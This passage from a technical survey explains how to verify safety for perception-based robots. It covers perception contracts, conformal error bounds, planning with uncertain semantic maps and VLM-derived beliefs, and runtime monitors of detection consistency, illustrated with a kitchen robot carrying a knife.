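Engineers can respond by narrowing the conditions that the guarantee covers. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe an algorithm that adjusts a contract using test data and the safety requirement. They applied it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. The algorithm identifies the states and environments in which the vehicle is safe, and the analysis can also find dangerous ones, such as a low sun. Avoiding the dangerous conditions is easier for an airline, which can postpone a landing until the sun is higher, than for a household, which can hardly promise that nobody will crouch.

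During operation, the robot has the report but not the true state, so it needs the contract in reverse, from report to true state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) maps each reported value to a bound on its error. The controller can use this bound to keep a larger distance when the report is less reliable.

### Error bounds that depend on the state

The engineer still needs a bound on the perception error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, derives one from test data. The engineer sorts K measured errors and takes the pth smallest as the bound, where p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new error is no larger than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the test errors. With 99 measurements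 and δ = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error.

A single bound for all situations can be needlessly large. Suppose the kitchen robot's distance errors are below 0.15 m for people 2 m away but reach 0.8 m for people 5 m away. A single bound for all distances might be 0.6 m, which is too large for the 0.475 m contract, but the robot decides whether to stop when a person is about 2 m away, where the errors are small enough. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calculates separate bounds for different states. The paper tests this on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The set of states that the car might reach was much smaller than with bounds calculated for each time step, which makes safety easier to prove.

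*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to choose how to divide the states into regions. The algorithm varies many candidate divisions and keeps those that give the tightest bounds. Each region needs its own data, at least 19 measurements for a 95% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound. With fewer, p is larger than K and there is no finite bound.

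"State" in this work means the system's own state, such as its position and speed. It does not include a person's posture unless the engineer adds it. A 95% bound can therefore be correct overall but wrong for every crouching person if crouching people appear in only 2% of scenes, because the bound may fail in up to 5% of scenes.

### When a toddler moves in

Suppose a family with a toddler moves into the house, the share of hard scenes rises from 2% to 10%, and the detector misses the toddler as often as it misses a crouching adult. The table compares how the methods perform after this change.

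| Method | What it needs | What it gives | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix, average rates | Error rates and a model of the controller | One probability of violation | Still 0.5% on paper, until somebody repeats the test |
| Confusion matrix for each kind of scene | Separate rates, and the share of each scene | A probability for any mix of scenes | 3.8%, from the old rates and the new shares |
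| Perception contract | A proof about the controller, and tests of perception | Safety while perception keeps to the contract | The proof is still valid, but perception breaks the contract in 11.5% of approaches |
| State-dependent conformal bound | Enough measurements for each region of states | An error bound that holds at a chosen rate | The chosen rate is no longer guaranteed |

None of the methods detects the change by itself. An engineer who has kept separate rates can at least recalculate the risk by changing one number, the share of scenes with somebody low down. If the family also starts cooking by candlelight, the engineer has no rates for that lighting, and somebody has to measure them in the kitchen.

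## Planning with uncertain propositions

Most of the calculations so far evaluate an existing plan. A planner can also account for uncertainty while it chooses a route, and keep the knife away from places where somebody might be. To do this, it needs more than "true" or "false" for near(person). Researchers have replaced that single value with a probability, a set of possible labels, or a list of states the room might be in. Each method's guarantee holds only under an assumption about perception that an engineer has to check.

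### A probability inside the proposition

Mapping software often stores a person's position as a Gaussian distribution, with a best estimate and a standard deviation that describes the typical error. From these the planner can calculate the probability that the person is within 1.5 m of any point on the route. Let possibly_near(person) be true when that probability is 0.01 or more. The kitchen rule becomes

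□(holding(knife) → ¬possibly_near(person))

When the robot is holding a knife, it may now go only where the probability of being near a person is below 1%. The new proposition, that this probability is below 1%, is still either true or false at every step, so the automaton works as before.

Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, plan with propositions of this form. In one of their examples, a drone has to bring supplies to a person and must not come too close to a pole on the way:

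◇reach(person) ∧ (¬near(pole) U reach(person))

Each proposition has its own probability threshold, so the engineer can be stricter about the pole than about the delivery. As with detector scores, the threshold should be low for a negated proposition such as near(person) and high for an unnegated one.

The table shows how far the kitchen robot has to stay from a person's estimated position to keep the probability of being within 1.5 m of them at 1%. The calculation includes only the error along the line between them, which slightly overstates the risk. The required distance is 1.5 m plus 2.33 standard deviations of that error.

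| Standard deviation of the position | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.73 m |
| 0.3 m | 2.20 m |
| 0.6 m | 2.90 m |
| 1.0 m | 3.83 m |

When a robot is uncertain where a person is, it can take a wider detour or go and look. Kantaros and colleagues assume that each measurement depends linearly on the object's position and has Gaussian noise of a known size. Under these assumptions, the planner can use a standard Kalman filter formula to calculate, before the robot takes a measurement, how much uncertainty will remain afterwards. It can therefore plan a route that passes a good viewpoint first and then goes closer to the person than would otherwise be acceptable. The planner can't predict in the same way whether the next image will show a person or a coat, because that depends on the image.

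### From one step to the whole plan

A 1% limit on the risk at each step can allow a higher risk over the whole plan. If the robot carries the knife for 20 steps and has just under a 1% chance of being near the person at each, its chance of being near them at some point could be almost 20%. The chance will usually be much lower if the person sits still, because the same few possible positions of the person account for the risk at neighbouring steps.

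The risk also grows with the number of people. For a rule about a whole class, such as "person", Kantaros and colleagues multiply the probability that an object is close by the probability that it belongs to the class, then use the largest result across all objects. If three people each have an independent 0.8% chance of being within 1.5 m, the largest value is 0.8% and the rule passes, but the chance that at least one of them is that close is about 2.4%.

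Their main theorem is that if a valid plan exists for the map and the sensor model, the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the search runs longer. They can't guarantee that a valid plan will still exist when new images force the robot to plan again, since this depends on what the images show. If none does, the kitchen robot could be halfway to the drawer with a knife and have no permitted way forward.

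Fu and colleagues, whose landmark map was used to define nearness formally, obtain a guarantee for the whole path. They take a region of possible maps that contains the true one with probability δ, for example 0.95. If the robot would break a safety rule at some step under even one of these maps, the planner treats that step as a violation. The true map doesn't change while the robot drives, so if it lies in the region, the check is valid at every step. With δ = 0.95, a plan that passes therefore keeps the rule with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of its number of steps.

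Goals follow the opposite rule, so a step counts towards "eventually visit a triangle" only if all the maps in the region agree on its label. Otherwise the label stays blank, which can't make an unfinished task look finished. The proof covers tasks that consist of reaching places, in a given order if necessary, together with "always" rules about safety.

Fu and colleagues simulated a robot tasked with visiting several coloured shapes. When the required confidence, δ, was 0.95, the robot skipped a triangle whose position was uncertain for one it could locate more precisely. At δ = 0.5, it accepted the first triangle and took a more efficient path. If no plan reaches the required confidence, the robot has to lower δ or give up.

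### When the sensor model is wrong

All these probabilities come from the sensor model. Suppose it gives a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the planner lets the robot pass the person at 2.2 m because the calculated probability of being near them is 1%. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, the probability at that distance is 12%. The plan still passes the check, because the checker uses only the calculated value.

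Errors shared by all the measurements are worse. Suppose one distance measurement has a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The average of 100 independent measurements has a standard deviation of only 0.06 m, and the rule then allows the robot to come as close as 1.64 m to the person's estimated position. If the depth camera places everybody 0.3 m too far away, the person is really about 1.34 m from the robot at that point, and the robot breaks the rule nearly every time it comes that close. Taking more images makes violations more likely, because it reduces the calculated uncertainty without reducing the shared error.

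Kantaros and colleagues suggest learning the size of the noise from training data. An engineer who does this should check the average error as well as the spread.

Even a correct noise model doesn't help with a person who isn't on the map. Kantaros and colleagues give the case of a robot that must stay 2 m from a pole but can detect it only from less than 2 m away. The robot has therefore broken the rule before it has a probability distribution for the pole. Both methods also assume that landmarks don't move. Fu and colleagues further assume that the class of each landmark is known, so their 95% guarantee doesn't cover a person whom the software has misclassified as a coat stand.

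### Conformalized maps

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that sensor models are inaccurate in practice, so the numbers stored in a map aren't true probabilities. Its planner treats them only as scores and uses conformal prediction to determine how reliable they are. This method, used in the last section to bound distance errors, here produces a set of labels for each patch of floor.

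The map divides the floor into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability of each possible label, such as "person", "tree" or "free". The method then has four steps.

1. **Score each calibration environment by its worst moment.** Somebody has recorded the true label of every cell there. For every observed cell at every moment, the software calculates 1 minus the probability that the map gives to the true label. The largest value is the environment's score: s = max(1 − pₜ(true label of cell j)), where the maximum runs over all paths, moments t and observed cells j.
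2. **Find the threshold.** The threshold ŝ comes from the same ranking rule as the bound on distance errors. For 50 environments and an error allowance of 10%, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up, so ŝ is the 46th smallest score.
3. **Build the label sets.** In a new environment, each observed cell keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − ŝ.
4. **Choose the most cautious label.** The planner treats the cell as whichever label in its set requires the largest safety distance.

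If the 46th smallest score is 0.93, each cell's set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.07. For a cell with probabilities of 0.85 for "tree", 0.09 for "person", 0.05 for "free" and 0.01 for "car", the set would contain "tree" and "person". In the researchers' simulation, the robot had to stay at least 0.5 m from trees and 4 m from people, so it would stay at least 4 m from this cell.

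The proof assumes that the new environment comes from the same source as the 50 others. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 51, so the chance that it is no larger than the 46th smallest calibration score is at least 46/51, or 90.2%. In that case, the map always gives the true label a probability of at least 1 − ŝ, so every set always contains the true label. A robot that keeps the largest distance required for any label in the set therefore keeps at least the distance required for the true one.

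The score has to use the worst moment because one wrong cell is enough for the robot to hurt somebody, and the engineer doesn't know in advance which path the robot will take. This makes the method cautious. A single badly mapped cell gives a whole environment a high score, and enough such environments push the threshold towards 1, where nearly every label stays in every set.

The sets can become so large that no route to the goal remains. The robot then explores, keeping its distance from everything, until new images have shrunk the sets. If exploring doesn't help, Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest using the highest success rate at which a route exists. For a robot with a knife, the engineer should set a minimum success rate, below which the robot puts the knife down and asks for help.

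### A person among trees

The researchers tested the planner in simulated outdoor areas of 70 by 25 m. Each contained a car, a truck, nine trees in rows and one person, usually close to the trees. A wheeled robot with a camera drove between random points. They used 50 areas for calibration and 61 for testing.

One of the two comparison planners gave each cell its most likely label. The other also built label sets, but it treated the map's probabilities as accurate and added labels to each set until their total probability reached the target. In the table, "sets complete" is the share of areas in which every set contained the true label throughout. For the planner without sets, it is the share in which every label was correct.

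| Planner | Target | Sets complete | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformalized map | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformalized map | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformalized map | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from the map's probabilities | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Sets from the map's probabilities | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Sets from the map's probabilities | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
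| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

There were more safe missions than missions with complete sets, so a wrong label often does no harm, presumably because the cell is far from the route. Most of the failures of the two simpler planners involved something partly hidden. In one case, a person stood half behind the trees, and the most likely label for that cell was "tree". With the simplest planner, the robot was already too close when it recognised the person. With the conformalized map, the cell's set still included "tree", "person" and "free", and the robot went round.

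At the 90% target, this caution made the average path 47% longer than planning with the most likely labels did. Sets built from the map's own probabilities should have been complete in 90% of areas but were complete in only 42%.

There were too few trials to settle the higher claims. One failed mission in 61 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7.5%, so the result is encouraging but doesn't confirm that the 95% target was met. Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute the shortfall in complete sets, 93.4% instead of 95%, to the limited number of environments and paths. The score should cover every possible path, but they had to approximate this with ten random paths in each calibration area.

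### What the 90% refers to

The 90% rate is an average over environments. In nine homes out of ten, every label set contains the true label the whole time. In the tenth, at least one set omits it at some point, and the robot may make the same mistake at the same armchair every evening. A family can't infer from the rate which kind of home it lives in, or that the robot will be safe on 90% of its trips through the kitchen.

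The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible choices of calibration environments. With the 46th smallest of 50 scores, about 43% of those choices would give a true rate below 90% because the environments happened to be easy. The experiments therefore used a stricter rule meant to keep this risk near 10%, which with 50 environments means taking roughly the 48th smallest score.

Some failures lie outside the guarantee altogether:

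- **Objects that return no measurement.** If the sensor gets no reading from a cell within its range, the method counts the cell as free floor. This is the closed-world assumption again. A person whom the depth camera fails to register has no label set, so there is nothing for the planner to be cautious about.
- **Objects outside the camera's view.** The proof requires a sensor that sees in all directions. The test robot's camera covered only 90°, although the researchers saw no mission fail for this reason.
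- **Moving regions.** The model assumes that everything stays in place. Somebody who gets up from the table is no longer covered.
- **Environments unlike the calibration set.** When the researchers changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, the share of areas with complete sets fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. Safe missions fell from 96.7% to 93.4%. The trees mattered more than the light.

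Sundarsingh and colleagues also ran the planner on a real robot among people, cars and motorcycles. They used the threshold from the simulated areas, so the guarantee didn't apply to those runs. They included a 99% setting, for which 50 environments aren't enough because the rule would require the 51st smallest of 50 scores.

For the kitchen robot, calibration would take the most work. Somebody would have to visit at least 50 homes like the ones where the robot will work and record what really occupies each patch of floor. Fifty arrangements of the same laboratory kitchen would support a claim only about that kitchen.

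### One plan for several possible states

Some propositions are about objects rather than cells on a map, such as whether the knife is in the gripper or the drawer is open, and robots increasingly use a VLM to check them. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* presents RoVLaP, a planner that keeps a belief (a probability distribution over the possible states of the world) instead of committing to a single answer. It looks for a plan that works in all the likely states.

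The VLM can answer each question with true, false or null, where null means that the image doesn't show enough to tell. If null is the most probable answer, the software uses a probability of 0.5. Otherwise it uses the probability of "true" relative to "false". It then combines this number p with the earlier belief β for the same proposition:

logit(β) ← logit(β) + logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

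This amounts to multiplying the odds. A probability of 0.5 has odds of 1, so it leaves the belief unchanged, which suits a null answer. But this also means a blocked view never makes the robot less sure. If the belief in near(person) was 2% before the fridge door opened, it stays at 2% while the door hides half the kitchen.

Agreement between answers raises the belief quickly. An answer of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Starting from 0.5, three such answers give odds of 64 to 1, or about 0.98, and ten give odds of about a million to one. This is right if each image provides independent evidence. If all the answers share one mistake, for instance because the same shadow falls across the knife in every image, the answers after the first add no evidence and the belief should stay at 0.8.

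### Selecting the likely states

RoVLaP builds whole states from single propositions by multiplying their probabilities and discarding impossible combinations, such as an arm holding two things when it has room for one. It then selects states from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a threshold θ. Suppose the belief is 0.8 that the kitchen robot is holding the knife and 0.08 that somebody is standing at the drawer.

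| holding(knife) | Person at the drawer | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | no | 0.736 | 0.736 |
| false | no | 0.184 | 0.920 |
| true | yes | 0.064 | 0.984 |
| false | yes | 0.016 | 1.000 |

With θ = 0.9, the plan has to work in the first two states, so the robot can't assume either that it has the knife or that it doesn't. But the set leaves out the third state, the only one in which driving to the drawer would hurt somebody, because selection depends only on how likely a state is, regardless of how harmful it would be. Raising θ to 0.95 includes the third state. An engineer could also add the harmful states by hand, however unlikely they are.

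A theorem in the paper guarantees that the set contains the true state if the errors in the beliefs add up to less than θ. The error for each proposition is the distance between the belief and the true value (0 or 1).

Multiplying the probabilities gives the true state a probability of at least 1 minus the summed error. If the summed error is below θ, this probability is more than 1 − θ. The states outside the set have a total probability of at most 1 − θ, so the true state must be in the set.

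The condition is strict. With θ = 0.9, the average error must be below 0.045 for 20 propositions and below 0.0075 for 120. A single confident mistake can break the condition, since a belief of 0.98 in the wrong value contributes an error of 0.98, which already exceeds θ. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where three answers share one error, unless the engineer sets θ above 0.98 and the other beliefs are almost perfect.

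A second result guarantees that taking more images will eventually bring the error below the threshold. For 20 propositions and θ = 0.9, the formula gives 16 images if each proposition is visible in half of them and the VLM always gives the correct value a probability of at least 60%. The guarantee requires the VLM to favor the correct value for every visible proposition in every image, and the state of the room must not change between images. A VLM that is right 95% of the time on average doesn't meet this requirement if its errors are always about the same sponge.

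### The book that wasn't in the gripper

The researchers tested RoVLaP on household tasks from ViPlan, without the true values that the benchmark's software normally supplies for unseen objects. In one task, the robot must put a hardback book on a shelf. At the start, a radio behind the gripper makes the arm look as though it is holding something. A planner that accepts the VLM's answer sends the robot straight to the shelf with an empty gripper.

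RoVLaP keeps both possibilities and finds a plan that suits either. The robot first tries to put the book on the shelf, which achieves nothing if the gripper is empty. Then it goes to the book, grasps it and puts it on the shelf. If it was holding the book all along, it wastes a little time picking it up again. (The plan as published omits the drives to the shelf.)

For comparison, the researchers had the same VLM, GPT-4.1, choose the actions itself, and had it supply one state to an ordinary planner.

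| | VLM chooses the actions | VLM supplies one state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks solved | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium tasks solved | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard tasks solved | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, simple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, medium | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First plan valid, hard | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The improvement is large, but planning for several states at the outset can't explain all of it. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid no more often than the single-state planner's, so some of the gain on those tasks must come from the robot updating its belief and planning again.

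The test was also small. The percentages fit 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials for each method, so the hard result is six tasks out of nine. The trials cover only eight combinations of task type and difficulty. The researchers left out the rest of the benchmark because the planner sometimes hung, returning neither a plan nor a failure. They treat this as a fault in borrowed software, which is fair when comparing ideas, but anyone building the robot would still count it as a failure, especially if the robot handles dangerous objects such as knives.

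RoVLaP defines a safe action as one whose preconditions hold in every state of the set. For example, opening a drawer is safe if the gripper is empty in every one of those states. The definition doesn't mention people, so an engineer would have to add the knife rule to the preconditions. The robot would then have to stay away from people as long as any state in the set has a knife in the gripper. If no plan works at the chosen threshold θ, the software searches for the highest threshold at which one does. The engineer should also set a minimum for this search.

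### Known true, known false and unknown

*Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels each proposition known true, known false or unknown, rather than assigning it a probability. An ordinary planner can't handle a third value, so the system represents each proposition with two ordinary ones, "known to be true" and "known to be false". When both are false, the value is unknown.

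This extends the idea behind area_clear to every proposition. An engineer had to define area_clear by hand for one rule. In the kitchen rule, area_clear can be replaced with known_clear, which means that near(person) is known to be false.

The planner can also include a sensing action, which is available only while a value is unknown. The result isn't available during planning, so the planner assumes the one it needs, such as "nobody at the drawer". If the robot looks and finds somebody, it makes a new plan. This assumption is harmless as long as the robot looks and waits for the result before taking the step that depends on it.

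Zhao and colleagues built test tasks from photographs, which the software showed to the robot's planner one viewpoint at a time. They ran each task ten times with GPT-4o. In one task, the robot had to open a drawer and remove whatever was inside. It succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 10% for the best system that didn't explicitly represent unknowns. In another, it had to weigh closed boxes to find the empty ones. It succeeded in 70% of runs, and the other systems never did. On a task with nothing hidden, one of the other systems also succeeded every time but took about twice as many steps, often to check things that were already clear. The researchers also had a four-legged Spot robot inspect cups from above before throwing away the empty ones, but they report no success rate.

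The guarantee depends on perfect perception, because the planning model assumes that every observation is correct. If the VLM wrongly reports that nobody is at the drawer, the planner treats the report as knowledge. A known value also never goes back to unknown, and it changes only when the robot makes a new observation or does something that affects it. If somebody walks to the drawer after the robot has looked there, the planner therefore still treats that person as absent. An engineer would have to add an age limit to the three values so that known_clear expires.

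### Cost, caution and remaining failures

| Method | Main cost | Where the caution comes from | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositions with probabilities | A measured noise model for the sensors | The robot stays farther from people whose position is uncertain | The noise model is wrong, or the person has moved or isn't on the map |
| Conformalized map | Dozens of fully labelled environments, and longer routes | Each cell counts as the most hazardous label in its set | The object returns no measurement or moves, or the home is unusual |
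| RoVLaP | A VLM question for every proposition, and a planner that may hang | The plan works in every state of the likely set | The VLM repeats one confident mistake, or a harmful state is too unlikely to be included |
| Known and unknown values | Extra looks during the task | The robot can't rely on a value that it hasn't observed | A wrong or outdated answer counts as known |

All of these methods would have trouble with the person who walked from the table to the fridge. The Gaussian distribution would still be centred on the chair. The conformalized map excludes people who move. If the VLM returned null because the fridge door was in the way, RoVLaP would keep its earlier belief that nobody was at the drawer. Three-valued propositions would keep the robot away only if it had never observed that part of the floor or the earlier observation had expired.

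A robot can use a probability or a label set to decide how much room to leave around people it has detected. It still needs limits on how old its observations can be, to account for people who move and people it has never seen.

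## Checking the propositions while the robot moves

A robot that keeps extra distance from people whose positions are uncertain can still encounter someone where its map shows empty floor. To catch this, engineers add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the rule against new observations while the robot acts. But the monitor also needs truth values, and it often gets them from the same perception system that gave the planner wrong information.

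### A monitor with the planner's blind spots

When the fridge door hid the person at the drawer, the predicted and reported labels for near(person) were both "false". A monitor that reads the reported label stays in the "safe" state no matter how often it checks.

Such a monitor is still useful because it makes up for errors in the action model, though not for errors in perception. It catches plans that go wrong where the camera can see it. If the person walks to the drawer in plain sight, the label changes to true and the monitor can stop the robot, even though the plan passed its check. If the knife sticks in the gripper at the drawer, the monitor can block the drive to the table.

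How much a second opinion adds depends on how often it fails in the same cases:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(planner misses) × Pr(monitor misses, given that the planner missed)

Suppose the planner's detector misses 1% of people. The other figures in the table are invented too.

| What the monitor reads | Share of the planner's misses that it also misses | People missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own label | 100% | 10 |
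| A second model's answer about the same image | 50% | 5 |
| A camera on the ceiling | 10% | 1 |
| A sensor whose 1% of misses are independent | 1% | 0.1 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates is correct only for the last row. To measure the middle column, the engineer has to find people the first detector misses, and at a 1% miss rate, finding 300 of them takes about 30,000 scenes. Faults outside the detector also matter, because two cameras that look up people in the same outdated scene graph will give the same wrong answer even if their lenses and software differ.

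### Satisfied, violated and unknown

A monitor with only two verdicts has to treat a missing label as true or false. Many monitors therefore have a third verdict. Those in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) can accept, reject or end inconclusively.

The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that a verdict may be inconclusive because the monitor has observed only the beginning of the run, or because it typically observes only some of the propositions. A robot should react differently to these two cases. An "always" rule can still be broken until the task ends, so its verdict over the whole run stays inconclusive even if the robot observes every proposition. The robot has no reason to stop for that, but it may have reason to stop when a label is missing at the current step.

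For the current step, the monitor can evaluate the kitchen rule with three values:

| holding(knife) | near(person) | Rule at this step |
|---|---|---|
| false | any value | satisfied |
| any value | false | satisfied |
| true | true | violated |
| true | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | true | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown |

The first row keeps the third value affordable. While the gripper is empty, a blocked view doesn't matter, and the robot can carry on.

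To evaluate the whole run, the monitor can track the set of states the automaton might be in. If near(person) is unknown while the robot holds the knife, the set grows from {safe} to {safe, broken}. Later observations of the current scene can't shrink it back to {safe}, because the automaton never leaves "broken". This is right for the log, since nobody knows whether the robot broke the rule, but a verdict that stays "unknown" for the rest of the day is useless for steering. The monitor should therefore keep one verdict for the log and another for the current step.

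*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) splits the "unknown" verdict into more specific ones. One of them means that, based on the monitor's information, the rule will never be violated, although it may never become clear that the rule was satisfied. A robot could reasonably continue after receiving that verdict.

The third value helps only when the software registers that an observation is missing. If the detector misses a person in full view, the verdict is still "satisfied".

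### When stopping is the wrong response

The simplest response to "unknown" is to stop, but a stationary robot can still do harm. The engineer should choose a response for each situation in advance.

| Situation | Unknown label | What a plain stop would do | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a knife past a blocked view | near(person) | Leave the blade where someone can walk into it | Draw the knife in over the robot's base, stop and look again; put the knife down if the view stays blocked |
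| Pouring boiling water | near(person) | Let the water keep flowing | Tilt the kettle back, then stop |
| Handing over tea | grasped(cup) | Keep hold of the cup | Stop, with little force in the arm, and ask |
| Leaving the kitchen | off(stove) | Leave the burner on | Go back and look, or switch off the cooker's supply |

A robot's response to a missing label must not depend on that label. The Cruise taxi chose its planned response to a collision according to which side had been hit, but its software had identified the wrong side. For the same reason, a robot that can't tell whether anyone is nearby shouldn't respond by driving across floor it can't see.

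The robot must also be able to carry out the response when it needs to. Before it picks up the knife, it can check that there is a free surface within reach along the route, which makes having somewhere to put the knife down a precondition of the drive.

### Rules about the detections themselves

A monitor can also check whether the perception system's output is consistent, which requires a logic that can refer to objects in a video. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) lets a formula pick out any object in a frame, read its class, confidence score and tracking number, and compare them with those of objects in another frame. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) extends TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which adds spatial relations, such as whether two bounding boxes overlap. Some of these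 checks can run on images that nobody has labelled.

One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules requires the software to give a new object a class within a second and then keep it. They cite the Tempe accident as a reason for such rules. The software in that car changed the woman's class from "vehicle" to "other" 5.2 seconds before the impact. If "other" counts as a class, the software broke the rule at that moment, four seconds before the car detected an emergency. But the rule would raise many false alarms. In a sample of six frames from ordinary traffic, covering a fifth of a second, the label of one tracked object switched between cyclist and pedestrian. They suggest a weaker version that requires the right class in four frames out of five.

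For the kitchen, a more useful rule is that a tracked person does not vanish in the middle of the view. Simplified from their version, it is

□ ∀x (confident(x) ∧ inside(x) ∧ X gone(x) → hidden(x))

∀x means "for every detected object x". Confident(x) is true if the detector's score for x is high, and inside(x) is true if x's box is well away from the edges of the image. Gone(x) is true if no object in the frame has x's tracking number, and hidden(x) is true if another object's box overlaps where x was. The formula therefore allows an object to disappear at the edge of the image or behind something, but not from open floor.

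The margin in inside(x) has to allow for the robot's own movement. If a camera with a 90° view and images 640 pixels wide turns at 90° a second and takes ten images a second, objects near the edge of the image shift by almost 90 pixels between frames. With a narrower margin, the monitor would raise an alarm every time the robot turned at that speed.

The rule catches a detector whose score for a person falls below the threshold for a few frames, a tracker that gives the person a new number, and mapping software that deletes somebody too early. It misses several other errors:

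- **A person who was never detected.** The formulas in the paper assume that the detector always detects objects. Without a detection there is no x for the rule to apply to.
- **A steady error.** If the software calls somebody a coat in every frame, or places them half a metre too far away, its output is consistent.
- **A person with low scores.** Somebody who never scores above the threshold may vanish at any time.
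- **A person behind the fridge door.** If the software has detected the door, hidden(x) is true and the rule is satisfied, although the robot has just lost sight of the one person in the room.

In a kitchen, every disappearance, explained or not, should therefore turn the person's position to "unknown".

A rule can also pass vacuously, when nothing in the data meets its conditions. In the six-frame sample, the vanishing rule passed this way because every object was close to an edge. A rule for pedestrians with a confidence above 0.8 also passed vacuously because the highest score was exactly 0.80.

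Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the vanishing rule to the KITTI tracking benchmark, a standard set of driving videos with reference labels for objects. They found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, their program found three such frames in less than two seconds. These results don't measure how many missed people the rule would catch, but they show that the reference labels engineers use to evaluate perception systems can be inconsistent.

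Their program checks recordings, whereas *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for a closely related logic that checks each frame as it arrives. Its rule about consistent detections requires an object with a high score in the middle of the image to have been there in the previous frame too. As worded, this raises an alarm when a person the detector has lost reappears, so there is no alarm if they never do. The team ran the monitor in a driving simulator with a cyclist crossing in the dark and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. Checking the rule took 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and about half a millisecond with ten, which is fast enough for an ordinary camera. The researchers don't report how many detection errors the monitor caught.

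### Reference pictures in place of predicates

All these rules still need somebody to build a detector for each thing they mention. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, propose to do without one. A trained encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, a vector that summarises what the image shows. The engineer supplies reference pictures of a condition, such as an object that the gripper hasn't grasped, and the encoder converts these too. The proposition is true if the current embedding is close enough to the nearest reference:

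min d(zₜ, z_ref) ≤ ε

Here zₜ is the current embedding, z_ref is the embedding of a reference picture, d is the distance between them, and ε is a threshold. The temporal operators work as in LTL. In one example, ε is 0.409 and the distances over four steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth distance exceeds ε, so "always not grasped" fails at that step, when the gripper closes on the object.

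The researchers set ε in two ways. The first maximises F1 on labelled runs. The second uses conformal prediction. For each calibration run, the software finds the largest distance at which the condition was really true, then sets ε from the ranking of these values. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the monitor then detects the condition in every frame where it holds during a new run. This method guards only against false negatives, so it suits near(person) but not off(stove).

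In a simulated driving task, F1 scores for the propositions were between 0.80 and 0.85. The conformal threshold raised the share of true cases found from 83% to 93% for a place the car had to reach. For the zone the car had to avoid, which was the proposition that mattered for safety, this more cautious method brought no gain, and the share fell from 94% to 92%.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested their monitor on recordings of real robot arms. Over five multi-phase tasks, it had a mean F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small VLM from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how a current VLM would do.

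A separate test on 15 recordings is more relevant to the knife:

| Proposition | Share of true cases found | Share of positive answers that were correct | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper holds an object | 75.0% | 72.1% | 70.1% |
| The gripper has released it | 100% | 16.2% | 16.3% |

The monitor missed a quarter of the frames in which the gripper held something, which is the dangerous error for holding(knife). The figures in the second row are possible only if it labeled nearly every frame "released". The researchers explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks like one that has just let go. The monitor still got the order right in all 15 recordings, because "first hold, then release" is easy to satisfy when "released" is almost always true. The reference labels came from the gripper's position sensor, which is the better source for holding(knife).

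This method avoids having to define "near" in metres, but the proposition's meaning now depends on the reference pictures, the encoder and the threshold. An embedding summarises the whole image, including the background, so a picture of a person in one kitchen may lie closer to a picture of the same kitchen empty than to one of a person in another kitchen. Nothing in the formula would reveal this. The two main limitations Kapoor and colleagues list are that people can't fully interpret the propositions and that performance depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant conditions.

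### One network for many rules

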